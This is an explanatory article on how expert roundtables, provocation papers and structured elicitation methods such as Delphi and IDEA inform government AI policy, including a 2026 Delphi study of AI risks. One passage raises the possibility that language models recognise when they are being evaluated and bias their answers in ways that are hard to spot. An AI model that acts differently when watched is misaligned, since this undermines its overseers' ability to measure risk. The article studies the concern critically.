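# How expert roundtables and provocation papers shape government AI policy

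## How roundtables and provocation papers work, and how to tell whether they mattered

An expert roundtable is an invitation-only, usually closed discussion of a set question among specialists and officials, followed by a written summary. A provocation paper is a short text that puts a pointed claim or question to experts or officials to start a debate. Since 2023, governments have relied on both to form their first positions on frontier AI, the term used at the UK's Bletchley Park summit that year for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Both formats are cheap and quick, but they leave little record, so it is often hard to tell later whether a particular meeting or paper affected what a government did.

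### Why officials ask outsiders

Much of the evidence on frontier AI is held by the companies that build it. The British security think tank RUSI brought together around 40 experts to discuss how much access outside evaluators should have to frontier models. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as "largely dependent on private companies" and lacking a shared definition of access. Participants thought that evaluators could no longer learn enough by sending queries to a model and reading its answers, as most earlier evaluations did.

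A speaker with long experience as an economic regulator made the same complaint more bluntly at an April 2025 meeting at Nesta, a British innovation charity. According to *xRisk and gradual disempowerment*, the anonymised note of the meeting, the speaker said that a person in a regulator's office does not know "2% of what's actually going on in the company". The speaker's remedy was for regulators to hire staff who can do the firm's technical analysis themselves, which the speaker thought worked badly but was probably better than the alternative. Inviting experts in for a day is a cheap substitute for hiring them. However, the same speaker noted that regulators can drift towards an industry's view simply by socialising with the people in it, and a roundtable with company staff is one more occasion for that.

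Published research only partly fills the gap. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that the speed of AI publication and weak standards for checking whether results can be reproduced leave policymakers with far too much noise relative to signal. They think this favours regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Officials who cannot tell which findings will hold up need experts who can, and whoever chooses those experts has a large influence on the advice.

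Roundtables also suit short consultation deadlines. The UK government issued its White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023 and took responses until 21 June. Policy Connect (2023) ran a "First Reactions" roundtable in Parliament on 19 April, the Ada Lovelace Institute convened another in May, and the Open Data Institute held a third on 13 June. Nobody could have commissioned and finished much new research in that time, but it was feasible to convene people who already had opinions.

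### A roundtable from invitation to publication

The organisations that convene and fund a roundtable may have a stake in its conclusions. In September 2026 Wilton Park, the conference arm of the UK Foreign Office, published *Harnessing and adopting AI* (Persons, 2026), a report on how governments in emerging economies can adopt AI. The report is unusually open about its origins, naming Google as the event's partner and a Google employee as a collaborator on the text. It concludes that governments should move past pilot projects and build the skills and trust to use AI widely. Google sells AI to governments, and the event's title already assumed that they should adopt it. Nothing in the report suggests that Google changed the conclusion, which may well be good advice. Other conveners have a more modest stake. The Social Cyber Institute, an Australian body that ran an executive workshop on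 AI policy in July 2026, offers the workshop as a product, which gives it some reason to present AI policy as being in crisis. A page headed *Your AI is moving faster than your policy can govern it* invites enquiries from prospective clients.

Organisers next choose the questions, which narrows the result before any expert speaks. All three of the 2023 roundtables dealt with the same White Paper, but they didn't all cover the same parts of it. The Open Data Institute's *Principles and power* (2023) explains that its organisers built the sessions on several but not all of the government's consultation questions and left some room for general reflections. The Ada Lovelace Institute concentrated on how people harmed by AI could get redress and what a central body supporting the regulators should do. Each summary therefore reflects its organisers' choice of questions and can't be taken as experts'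 overall view of the White Paper.

The July 2026 workshop shows the same effect more clearly. The Social Cyber Institute's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026) reports that participants identified "power and sovereignty" as the most urgent of five policy clusters. The institute's sales page lists the same five as "fault lines" to map, with power and sovereignty first. The summary also states that its framing is largely the organiser's own. The ranking may reflect what participants believed, but they seem to have been ranking items from the organiser's list, in which case a problem missing from the list could not have ranked first.

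Easy agreement is a warning sign that the invitation list was too narrow. In April 2026 the British International Studies Association (BISA) brought analysts from the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office together with academics from several fields. Stringfellow (2026), in *First BISA Policy Lab on governance and artificial intelligence (AI)*, was struck that participants across three sessions seemed to hold similar views, and hoped that this would spur further work. It may, but agreement among people chosen by one association is weak evidence of agreement in the field, and the summary doesn't list who declined or who was never invited. RUSI's participants noticed a similar gap in their own field and called for wider participation from beyond Western institutions.

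Most meetings then open with a paper or a talk, which sets the terms that everyone else uses. At Nesta the first speaker showed slides that ranged from Elon Musk's views on government waste to an article on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society by handing over one decision after another to machines. One of the article's authors was in the room and explained it at length. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether the thesis was right, and even speakers who disagreed had to argue in its terms. Survey results can also steer a discussion. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that OECD staff presented survey results "to lead the discussion", after which the co-chairs took the group through set items. Background reading steers more gently. Seger's *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (2024), a briefing compiled for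 a roundtable, covers definitions, the UK's AI sector and existing policy, which at least gives everyone the same facts, provided that the facts are right. The Social Cyber Institute's *Three Case Briefs*, which served as workshop material, carried a notice telling users to check the contents for accuracy before sharing them, but participants in a live session rarely have time to do so.

The discussion usually runs under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it. Under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else present. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide by an American research institute, dates the Rule's adoption to 1927. A host who wants the contents kept private must also declare the event off the record, although people often wrongly assume that the Rule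 alone makes a meeting secret. The Rule can also cover only part of a meeting. Policy Connect, for example, used it for an event but published the names of the chair and four opening speakers.

The Rule helps people speak candidly. An official can admit to not understanding something, and a company researcher can describe a problem that the employer's press office would rather not discuss. But readers can't weigh a claim by who made it. RUSI's summary includes the line "Participants stressed that external access creates major security concerns", which would mean something different coming from an independent security specialist than from a developer that would prefer not to open up its models, and both kinds of people attended. Anonymity can also fail. The Nesta note replaces names with numbers but leaves in one speaker's first name and a description of that person's career, and elsewhere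 it prints a remark together with the instruction not to attribute it.

The rapporteur then writes the summary, and so decides what the record holds. Wilton Park's standing notice describes its reports as "rapporteurs' personal interpretations of the proceedings" that do not represent government policy or even necessarily the rapporteur's own views. The editor's note to the September 2026 report adds that Persons used AI tools to draft some sections but did all the analysis himself and kept full responsibility for the conclusions. These disclosures are honest, but they fit poorly with the body of the report, where "leaders concluded", participants "converged" and "there was agreement", with no record of how many agreed or to what. A busy official will probably read the conclusion and skip the notice. The Social Cyber Institute's summary handles this better by stating at the very top that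 its points "do not represent a consensus among participants".

Readers can rarely see how a rapporteur has rearranged a discussion, but they can in the Nesta note because someone left in the recording's timestamps. One regulator's gloomy account of what regulation can achieve begins about 45 minutes into the meeting. The note follows it directly with a more hopeful reply from another speaker with a regulatory background, which came some 40 minutes later, at one hour and 25 minutes. The edit is sensible, since the second speaker was answering the first, and it makes the exchange readable. But it also makes a late afterthought look like an immediate rebuttal, which no reader could know without the timestamps.

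Some records don't come from the convener. *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives one participant's view of the institute's meeting, and Cantwell-Corn takes sole responsibility for omissions and errors. Stringfellow was a master's student when she wrote up the BISA event for the public, and attendees received a separate readout.

Organisers may let participants correct the text before publication. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique released *Is international AI governance achievable?* (2024) as an interim note and invited comments before finishing its final report. The organisers of the Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* asked participants to comment on a draft. Comments catch errors, but they may also bias the text, because the people most likely to send detailed ones are those with staff to write them or a position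 to defend. A large group of authors can agree to publish without resolving every disagreement, as when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned in a workshop-based paper that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point".

A label can also make a published document seem more authoritative than it is meant to be. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the chairs of the Bletchley roundtables, is labelled "Policy paper" on the government's website. But the UK says in the introduction that it is publishing the document as chair of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document".

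### The provocation paper

A provocation paper gives roundtable participants something to react to. The clearest account of the form comes from outside AI. In *Provocations*, Reed, Śliwa and Prasad (2024) look back on a section of the journal *Management Learning* that published "essay-like, polemical writing" on important and topical issues. A provocation in this sense takes a side and leaves objections to others. It need not be fair to every view, and it may raise a question without answering it.

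Few papers on AI policy are called provocation papers. The closest match is Reset.Tech Australia's *The breadth of AI risks across Australia*, a "thought piece" offered "as a provocation". It covers eight areas of concern, from environmental damage to "ultra-processed healthcare", and aims to open up new lines of thought for regulators. A talk titled *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* also uses the word "provocation", for its argument that AI has not yet delivered what society asked of it. Most papers that serve the same purpose have other labels. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, tell policymakers to stop organising debate around superintelligence, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published their text as a "position paper". The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which proposes a new treaty, is a "discussion paper".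 *The new politics of AI*, which the British think tank IPPR aimed at the Paris summit, is a "briefing". Chatham House drew on a virtual expert roundtable to write a "research paper" that aims to challenge four common assumptions in AI policy.

Because the label is a poor guide, it is better to look at what a paper is for. In a consultation document, such as the 2023 White Paper, a government asks set questions and invites anyone to answer by a closing date. An evidence review gathers what researchers know, usually at the request of someone in office. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, draws on empirical research, history and simulations to derive principles for policy. A consensus statement records what a group of people are willing to put their names to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI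 Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists its contributors before the introduction, so readers can see whose agreement it claims, and includes a section on how the text was produced.

A provocation makes none of these commitments. It also differs from an ordinary policy paper, which is meant to give "a comprehensive and persuasive argument" for a set of recommendations, according to *Targeting tools*, a guide from the British development think tank ODI. The categories overlap. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that the UK government issued to support the Bletchley summit, had an expert review panel but, like a provocation, does not represent government policy or the panel's views.

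The difference matters when tracing influence. If a government adopts a consensus statement's recommendation, its policy at least matches the considered view of a known group. A provocation paper may succeed by making officials argue, even if they reach a position its author never proposed.

### What counts as use

A meeting or paper can matter in more than one way. The usual terms for these owe most to Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use social research. In instrumental use, the meeting or paper changes a specific decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials see a problem, without pointing to any one decision. In symbolic use, officials cite it to support something they had already decided, or point to experts' ongoing deliberations as a reason to delay a decision.

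The three-way division is simpler than Weiss's own account, since *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) sets out seven ways of thinking about use. In *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, Alkin and King trace the three broad categories to two older lines of work, on educational testing and social research methods. They note that scholars later added a fourth category, "process use", for what people gain from taking part in a study, whatever its findings. Process use fits roundtables well, because a civil servant may forget the summary but still have learned whom to call when a new model comes out.

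Weiss thought conceptual use was the common case. Carrie Conaway, recommending Weiss's 1977 article on the subject, quotes her finding that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Counting how often policy documents mention a roundtable would therefore miss much of the influence Weiss had in mind, because conceptual use can change a great deal without leaving a citation. The count would also include a good deal of symbolic use, which consists of citation and may change nothing. *Using Research*, the William T. Grant Foundation's guide for people who work with policymakers, has a category for this called "political uses", in which decision makers have taken their stance before the research enters.

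### Testing a claim of influence

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. The investigator takes each piece of evidence and asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the evidence should move a reasonable person:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

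Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence would be just as likely whether the claim is true or false, so even impressive-looking evidence doesn't change the odds.

Every number in this example is invented. A roundtable proposes requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. Eight months later the government announces this requirement, and the organisers claim the credit. An investigator wants to test whether the officials who wrote the policy took the idea from the roundtable. Before looking at the policy, the investigator gives this a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25.

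If the officials took up the idea, the final policy would very likely contain a reporting duty, say 90%, since ministers might still have dropped it. Even if the officials had never opened the roundtable's note, there was perhaps a 60% chance that the policy would contain one, because a dozen other groups had proposed the same thing and other industries already have reporting duties. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the organisers' best evidence raises the probability of the claim from 20% to about 27%.

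Now suppose nobody else had proposed a similar duty, so the chance of it appearing without the roundtable was only 5%. The same match then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 4.5 and the probability to about 82%. The policy and the proposal are identical in both versions, so the whole difference comes from what other people had been saying. The organisers of a roundtable have little reason to research that, and they will not mention it in their press release.

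Further evidence changes the odds in the same way. In the crowded field, the odds were 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The policy might also repeat an unusual phrase from the roundtable's note that appears in none of the rival proposals. Officials who borrowed the idea might copy such a phrase one time in five, while officials who had not would come up with it perhaps one time in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability to about 88%. If the phrase is absent, the probability falls only to about 23%, because most borrowers reword what they borrow. Ratios can be multiplied like this only when each piece of evidence adds something new, so two officials who repeat the same line from a press release count as one piece of evidence.

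Real cases do not come with such numbers, and making them up risks false precision. The second question, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, is the useful one because enthusiasts for a meeting seldom ask it. It can be used to test four kinds of evidence.

Timing is mostly useful for ruling out claims of influence. A roundtable or paper cannot have shaped a policy that officials had already settled, and a dated draft containing the policy from before the meeting is nearly conclusive evidence that the meeting didn't shape it. A roundtable that came before the policy is only weak evidence of influence, since in a busy year almost every policy follows one.

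Wording shared by a paper and a policy is stronger evidence of influence the more distinctive it is. A shared recommendation to "strengthen international cooperation" is no evidence, but a shared number, definition or unusual list may be strong evidence, once somebody has checked that the two texts didn't both copy it from a third.

Officials may acknowledge expert input in citations, speeches, interviews or thanks. This shows that they knew of the input, but they may have used it only symbolically or thanked the experts out of politeness. An acknowledgement is stronger evidence of influence when the official says what changed, and strongest when the admission is unflattering, for example that the department had been about to do something else.

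Records of the decision include minutes, successive drafts, advice to ministers and budget papers. They are the strongest of the four when officials wrote them at the time, before anyone had credit to claim. They are also the hardest to get, because governments may keep them closed for years. Even in these records, the Chatham House Rule bars an official who picked up an idea at a meeting from noting who suggested it. The lack of any mention in the public record is therefore weak evidence against influence, but the evidence is much stronger if someone has read the files and found nothing there either.

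## Methods for drawing out and combining expert judgement

A roundtable is usually summarised in prose, which can hide how far apart the participants were. "Experts saw a significant risk" could describe a room where everyone would have said 10%, or one where four people would have said 2% and a fifth 60%. Elicitation methods, which are procedures for drawing judgements out of experts, are meant to record what each person believes before anyone writes the summary. Most also include a rule for combining the separate answers into one.

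### What open discussion does badly

Suppose an official wants to know the probability that AI will cause a disaster of some defined size within five years, and five experts would privately answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. A spread like this is common when there is little data.

If the five meet in a room and the expert who believes 60% is a famous scientist who speaks first, the others must decide whether to contradict the scientist in front of a civil servant. Some will start from 60% and adjust downwards instead of starting from their own figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The expert who believes 1% may say nothing, out of politeness or because they assume the scientist knows something they don't. The chair hears no objection, and the rapporteur writes that participants saw a serious risk. If the most senior person had believed 1%, the same five people might have produced a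 reassuring summary.

The official can't detect any of this from the summary, which would read the same if five people had reached that view independently. Discussion is still useful because people bring evidence that others lack and sometimes discover that they were answering different questions. Structured methods are designed to let experts exchange reasons while protecting their private judgements.

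### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The organisers choose a panel of experts and write the questions. Each expert answers alone, usually with reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the comments, without names, and each expert may revise their answer. The organisers repeat this step for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

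Anonymity keeps seniority from swaying the panel, since nobody knows which comment came from the famous scientist. Nobody speaks first, and experts can disagree without interrupting anyone. However, seeing the panel's answers also puts pressure on experts to conform. An expert who answered 60% and learns that most of the panel said 5% or less may revise the estimate because of a good argument, because being the outlier is uncomfortable, or because it is the third questionnaire and revising is easier than writing a defence. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a panel has become more accurate.

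The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question and make a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them, usually with a moderator, but do not have to agree. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

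For each quantity, IDEA also asks experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. One expert might answer 10%, with a range of 3% to 30% and 80% confidence in the range. Asking for a plausible high and low is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts imagine being wrong. The confidence figure matters because two experts can give the same range but differ greatly in how confident they are in it.

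### Three ways to combine five answers

Both methods can leave the official with five different numbers, so somebody has to pick a rule for combining them. The simplest is the arithmetic mean:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the average of the middle two when their number is even. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Each probability p becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p). The odds are multiplied together, the nth root gives the combined odds O, and these are turned back into a probability:

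O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and combined probability = O / (1 + O)

For the five invented experts, the mean estimate is 78 / 5 = 15.6% and the median is 5%. As odds, their estimates are about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is about 0.071, which is a probability of about 6.6%.

The rules react differently when one member of the panel changes:

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
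|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| The highest answer rises to 90% | 21.6% | 5% | 9.2% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |
| The 60% expert drops out | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

One expert's answer accounts for 12 of the mean's 15.6 percentage points. That is reasonable if each of the five experts is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem, but not if this expert misread the question. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which protects against a crank but also discards a warning from the one expert who has noticed something the others missed. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which barely affects the mean. However, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined result zero.

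The mean of the five experts' estimates is about one in six, the median is one in twenty, and the geometric mean of odds is about one in fifteen. If the minister's department acts on any risk above 10%, only the mean would trigger action. All three figures accurately summarise the same answers, so an adviser who wants a particular outcome could choose between them without lying. The safest briefing also gives the spread, reporting that four experts said 10% or less and one said 60%, and explains the fifth expert's reasons.

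### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

In the largest recent exercise of this kind, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

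The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. They could track responses only for the invitations and nominations, where 163 of 826 people (about 20%) took part. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers say it did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting. Many panel members are also named as authors of the article, although the core team kept them out of the design and analysis.

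The questions covered 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 kinds fall into seven groups: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

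They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because they feared that a figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts. They accept that the experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

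These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
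| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the top risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. Even so, competitive dynamics, which tied for first, is missing from the executive summary's list of highest-severity risks, so an official who read only the summary would not learn how highly the panel rated it.

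The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Average severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for the riskiest items, which may mean that experts thought them easier to reduce or only that they had further to fall. The authors say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their study design.

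"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. Pilot testers found the original financial threshold of $10 billion too low, since some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Of two experts who both answered 20%, one may have been picturing a pandemic and the other a year of heavy losses from online fraud. A minister who is told that "18 of 24 AI risks have at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe" will probably think of events like the pandemic.

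The percentages are also means of the panel's answers. The article reports that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and when a few answers are much higher than the rest, the mean lies above the median, as in the invented panel of five. Fewer than 18 risks might well have passed 10% if the researchers had used medians. This doesn't make the mean wrong. The article describes 10% as a reference level with no special status. It also warns readers not to treat the 18 figures as evidence of a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, which the researchers didn't ask about.

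The panel agreed more on who is vulnerable and who should act. It rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 economic sectors, it rated information and national security the most vulnerable, followed closely by finance. For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median, though a supplement puts the second figure at 50%. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

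In a separate question, all participants could pick three top concerns from the full list, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. A government could cite either ranking, and there is no way to tell which one represents the panel's overall judgement.

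A Delphi study should be able to show whether people changed their minds, but the results section gives only the panel's final answers, with no measure of how far they moved between rounds. The survey software also filled in each participant's earlier answers at the start of a new round. This saved effort but made it easiest to leave them alone, so an unchanged answer could reflect either firm belief or a lack of time. Participants received each other's reasons in full, along with summaries, some of them generated by AI. The comments show that at least some participants read those reasons. One argued that colleagues were overlooking the part users play in producing toxic content. Another noticed that the panel had never settled whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

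The authors acknowledge other limits. Their panel consists of specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. Rating only their own fields could add to this. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two in Africa. Some groups were small, and environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, had only 34 self-declared experts. The panel wasn't asked which mitigations would work and never compared regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, so the study's closing call for all three is the authors' argument from the results.

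### IDEA in quantitative risk modelling

The Delphi panel judged whole categories of harm. Risk modellers prefer to break one harm into steps and ask about each, which gives experts a narrower question. In the pilot study that *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* describes, Murray and colleagues tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it at a large company. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and estimated, for each, the group's chance of success with a language model that could solve that exercise and nothing harder.

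The researchers invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and nine came. Two of them left after an hour, and the researchers later discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each exercise, including five for discussion. They concluded that the best models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

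In the published answers, the two groups' averages were almost the same after the easiest exercise, at 28% and 27%, but were 58% and 33% after the fourth. The three people in the higher group began the fourth exercise with answers between 40% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60%, while the two in the lower group moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Discussion of this exercise brought answers closer together within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25.

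The group with the higher estimate reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The lower group thought success in tidy exercises means little because real malware work is messy. Only five people were left by then, so the gap may partly reflect who happened to be in each group. But an organiser who had run only one group would have reported either 58% or 33%, with strong agreement in either case. Averaging all five answers doesn't solve the problem, because it gives 48%, which nobody in either group believed.

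The design also shows how hard it is to avoid anchoring. Everyone started from the organisers' figure of 25%, and some participants said afterwards that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

A fuller version followed in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe risk as a product of four quantities:

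yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts estimate these quantities for about five levels of AI capability. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the ranges they gave, which turns their uncertainty about each part into uncertainty about the total. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so it doesn't mix the assumptions of people who were picturing different attacks. All experts have equal weight, so an outlier still affects the result, as it would with an arithmetic mean.

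Breaking a problem into steps makes each question easier and shows which step the experts disagree about, but it also compounds any errors they share. If an estimate is the product of four quantities and the panel is 50% too high on each, the result will be about five times the correct value (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), even though no single answer looks absurd. Finer steps can also leave out routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for when judging the whole problem.

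### Too few experts, and language models as substitutes

One such model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert, and few people are qualified to do it well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 experts where this shortage was a theme. Participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who have deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity and also a good grasp of how AI is developing, and that such people are even rarer than ordinary specialists. Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect understanding of AI's development to spread with time. Murray is one of the paper's three main authors, so it isn't an independent review of his method. It also reports the experts' views as an ordinary roundtable would, with phrases such as "broad agreement" and no count of who agreed.

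The workshop considered two substitutes for specialists. One was superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions on many subjects and might match specialists on some questions. Participants doubted they could do so on very technical ones, such as how much a particular AI skill helps at one stage of a cyberattack. In the December 2025 methodology, superforecasters have the smaller role of questioning the specialists' reasoning during the discussion. This seems sensible, because they are good at probability but know little about malware.

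Using language models is cheaper than consulting human experts. In the same methodology, Murray and colleagues had a model play five cybersecurity experts, each with an invented background and temperament, and averaged the answers. They report that the estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed sensibly when the attacker or defender became stronger. Estimates based on two different hacking benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The model's answers also closely tracked those of one of two human groups.

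This support is weaker than it sounds, because consistent answers can still be wrong. Matching one human group also means little when two human groups can disagree as much as those in the pilot did. Five characters played by one model share whatever it learned in training, so their answers are much closer to one opinion than to five. Jackson and colleagues accept that absolute accuracy remains unproven, and cite research in which answers varied between language models and leaned towards well-documented subjects.

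The paper also objects that using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is circular. As systems get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to spot. The estimates may also lack legitimacy, since ministers may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's. The paper therefore favours hybrid methods in which people oversee and check the automated estimates. A language model could usefully produce a first draft for experts to criticise, although their judgements would then be anchored to that draft.

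### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If an expert says 20% and nothing happens, the expert may still have been right. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together, often with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the disaster in the invented example never happens, the median of 5% scores 0.003 and the mean of 15.6% scores 0.024. If it does happen, the median scores 0.90 and the mean 0.71. On a single question, the rule whose forecast was closer to the outcome scores better, so we need many questions with clear answers to find out which rule or panel is more accurate.

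Expert judgements about catastrophic AI risk are hard to check against outcomes. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the events AI risk models describe haven't happened, and that the models are meant to help prevent them. The forecasts in the 2026 Delphi study run until September 2030, and even then they will be hard to score because the study's categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

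Researchers can compare experts with other forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that runs forecasting tournaments, in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's figures. Much of that gap may come from definitions, since the tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths and the panel's was one million deaths or $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a generous standard by which 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

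A disagreement between specialists and superforecasters doesn't show which group is right, because both are only forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years and often had precedents. That record is a reason to take their lower estimates seriously, but it doesn't show that they can predict unprecedented disasters.

Some parts of a risk model can be tested sooner. Modellers could publish their predictions before an uplift study, which measures how well people perform a task with and without AI. One of the cyberattack models already predicts that once AI reaches a given level, a certain kind of ransomware attack will increase enough for security companies to notice. If they see no increase, the model needs revising. Murray and colleagues also tested a human reviewer by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along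 with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was judging the numbers and not just approving them, though the check was small, with only one reviewer and three alterations.

### What structure cannot fix

Structured methods can stop a senior speaker from swaying everyone else's answers, and they leave a record of disagreement that a rapporteur can't quietly smooth away, but they can't fix an unrepresentative panel. Suppose that 80% of a field thinks the chance of some disaster is 2% and the other 20% thinks it is 30%, so the average across the field is 7.6%. If the worried minority is three times as likely to accept an invitation, it will fill about 43% of the seats, and the panel's average will be 14%. The estimate has crossed the 10% line even though nobody has changed their mind or misunderstood anything. Inviting ten times as many people in the same way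 would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

The bias can run the other way when a company with a product to sell draws up the invitation list. The remedy in both cases is to report who was invited and who declined, ask a few of those who declined for their views, and give more weight to underrepresented groups. These steps are tedious, and a government department with three weeks to prepare a meeting will rarely take them.

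If nobody on a panel has useful evidence, further rounds of questioning will probably make the answers more alike without making them better informed. According to Jackson and colleagues, risk modelling relies on expert estimates partly because evaluations of AI systems don't measure what the models need.

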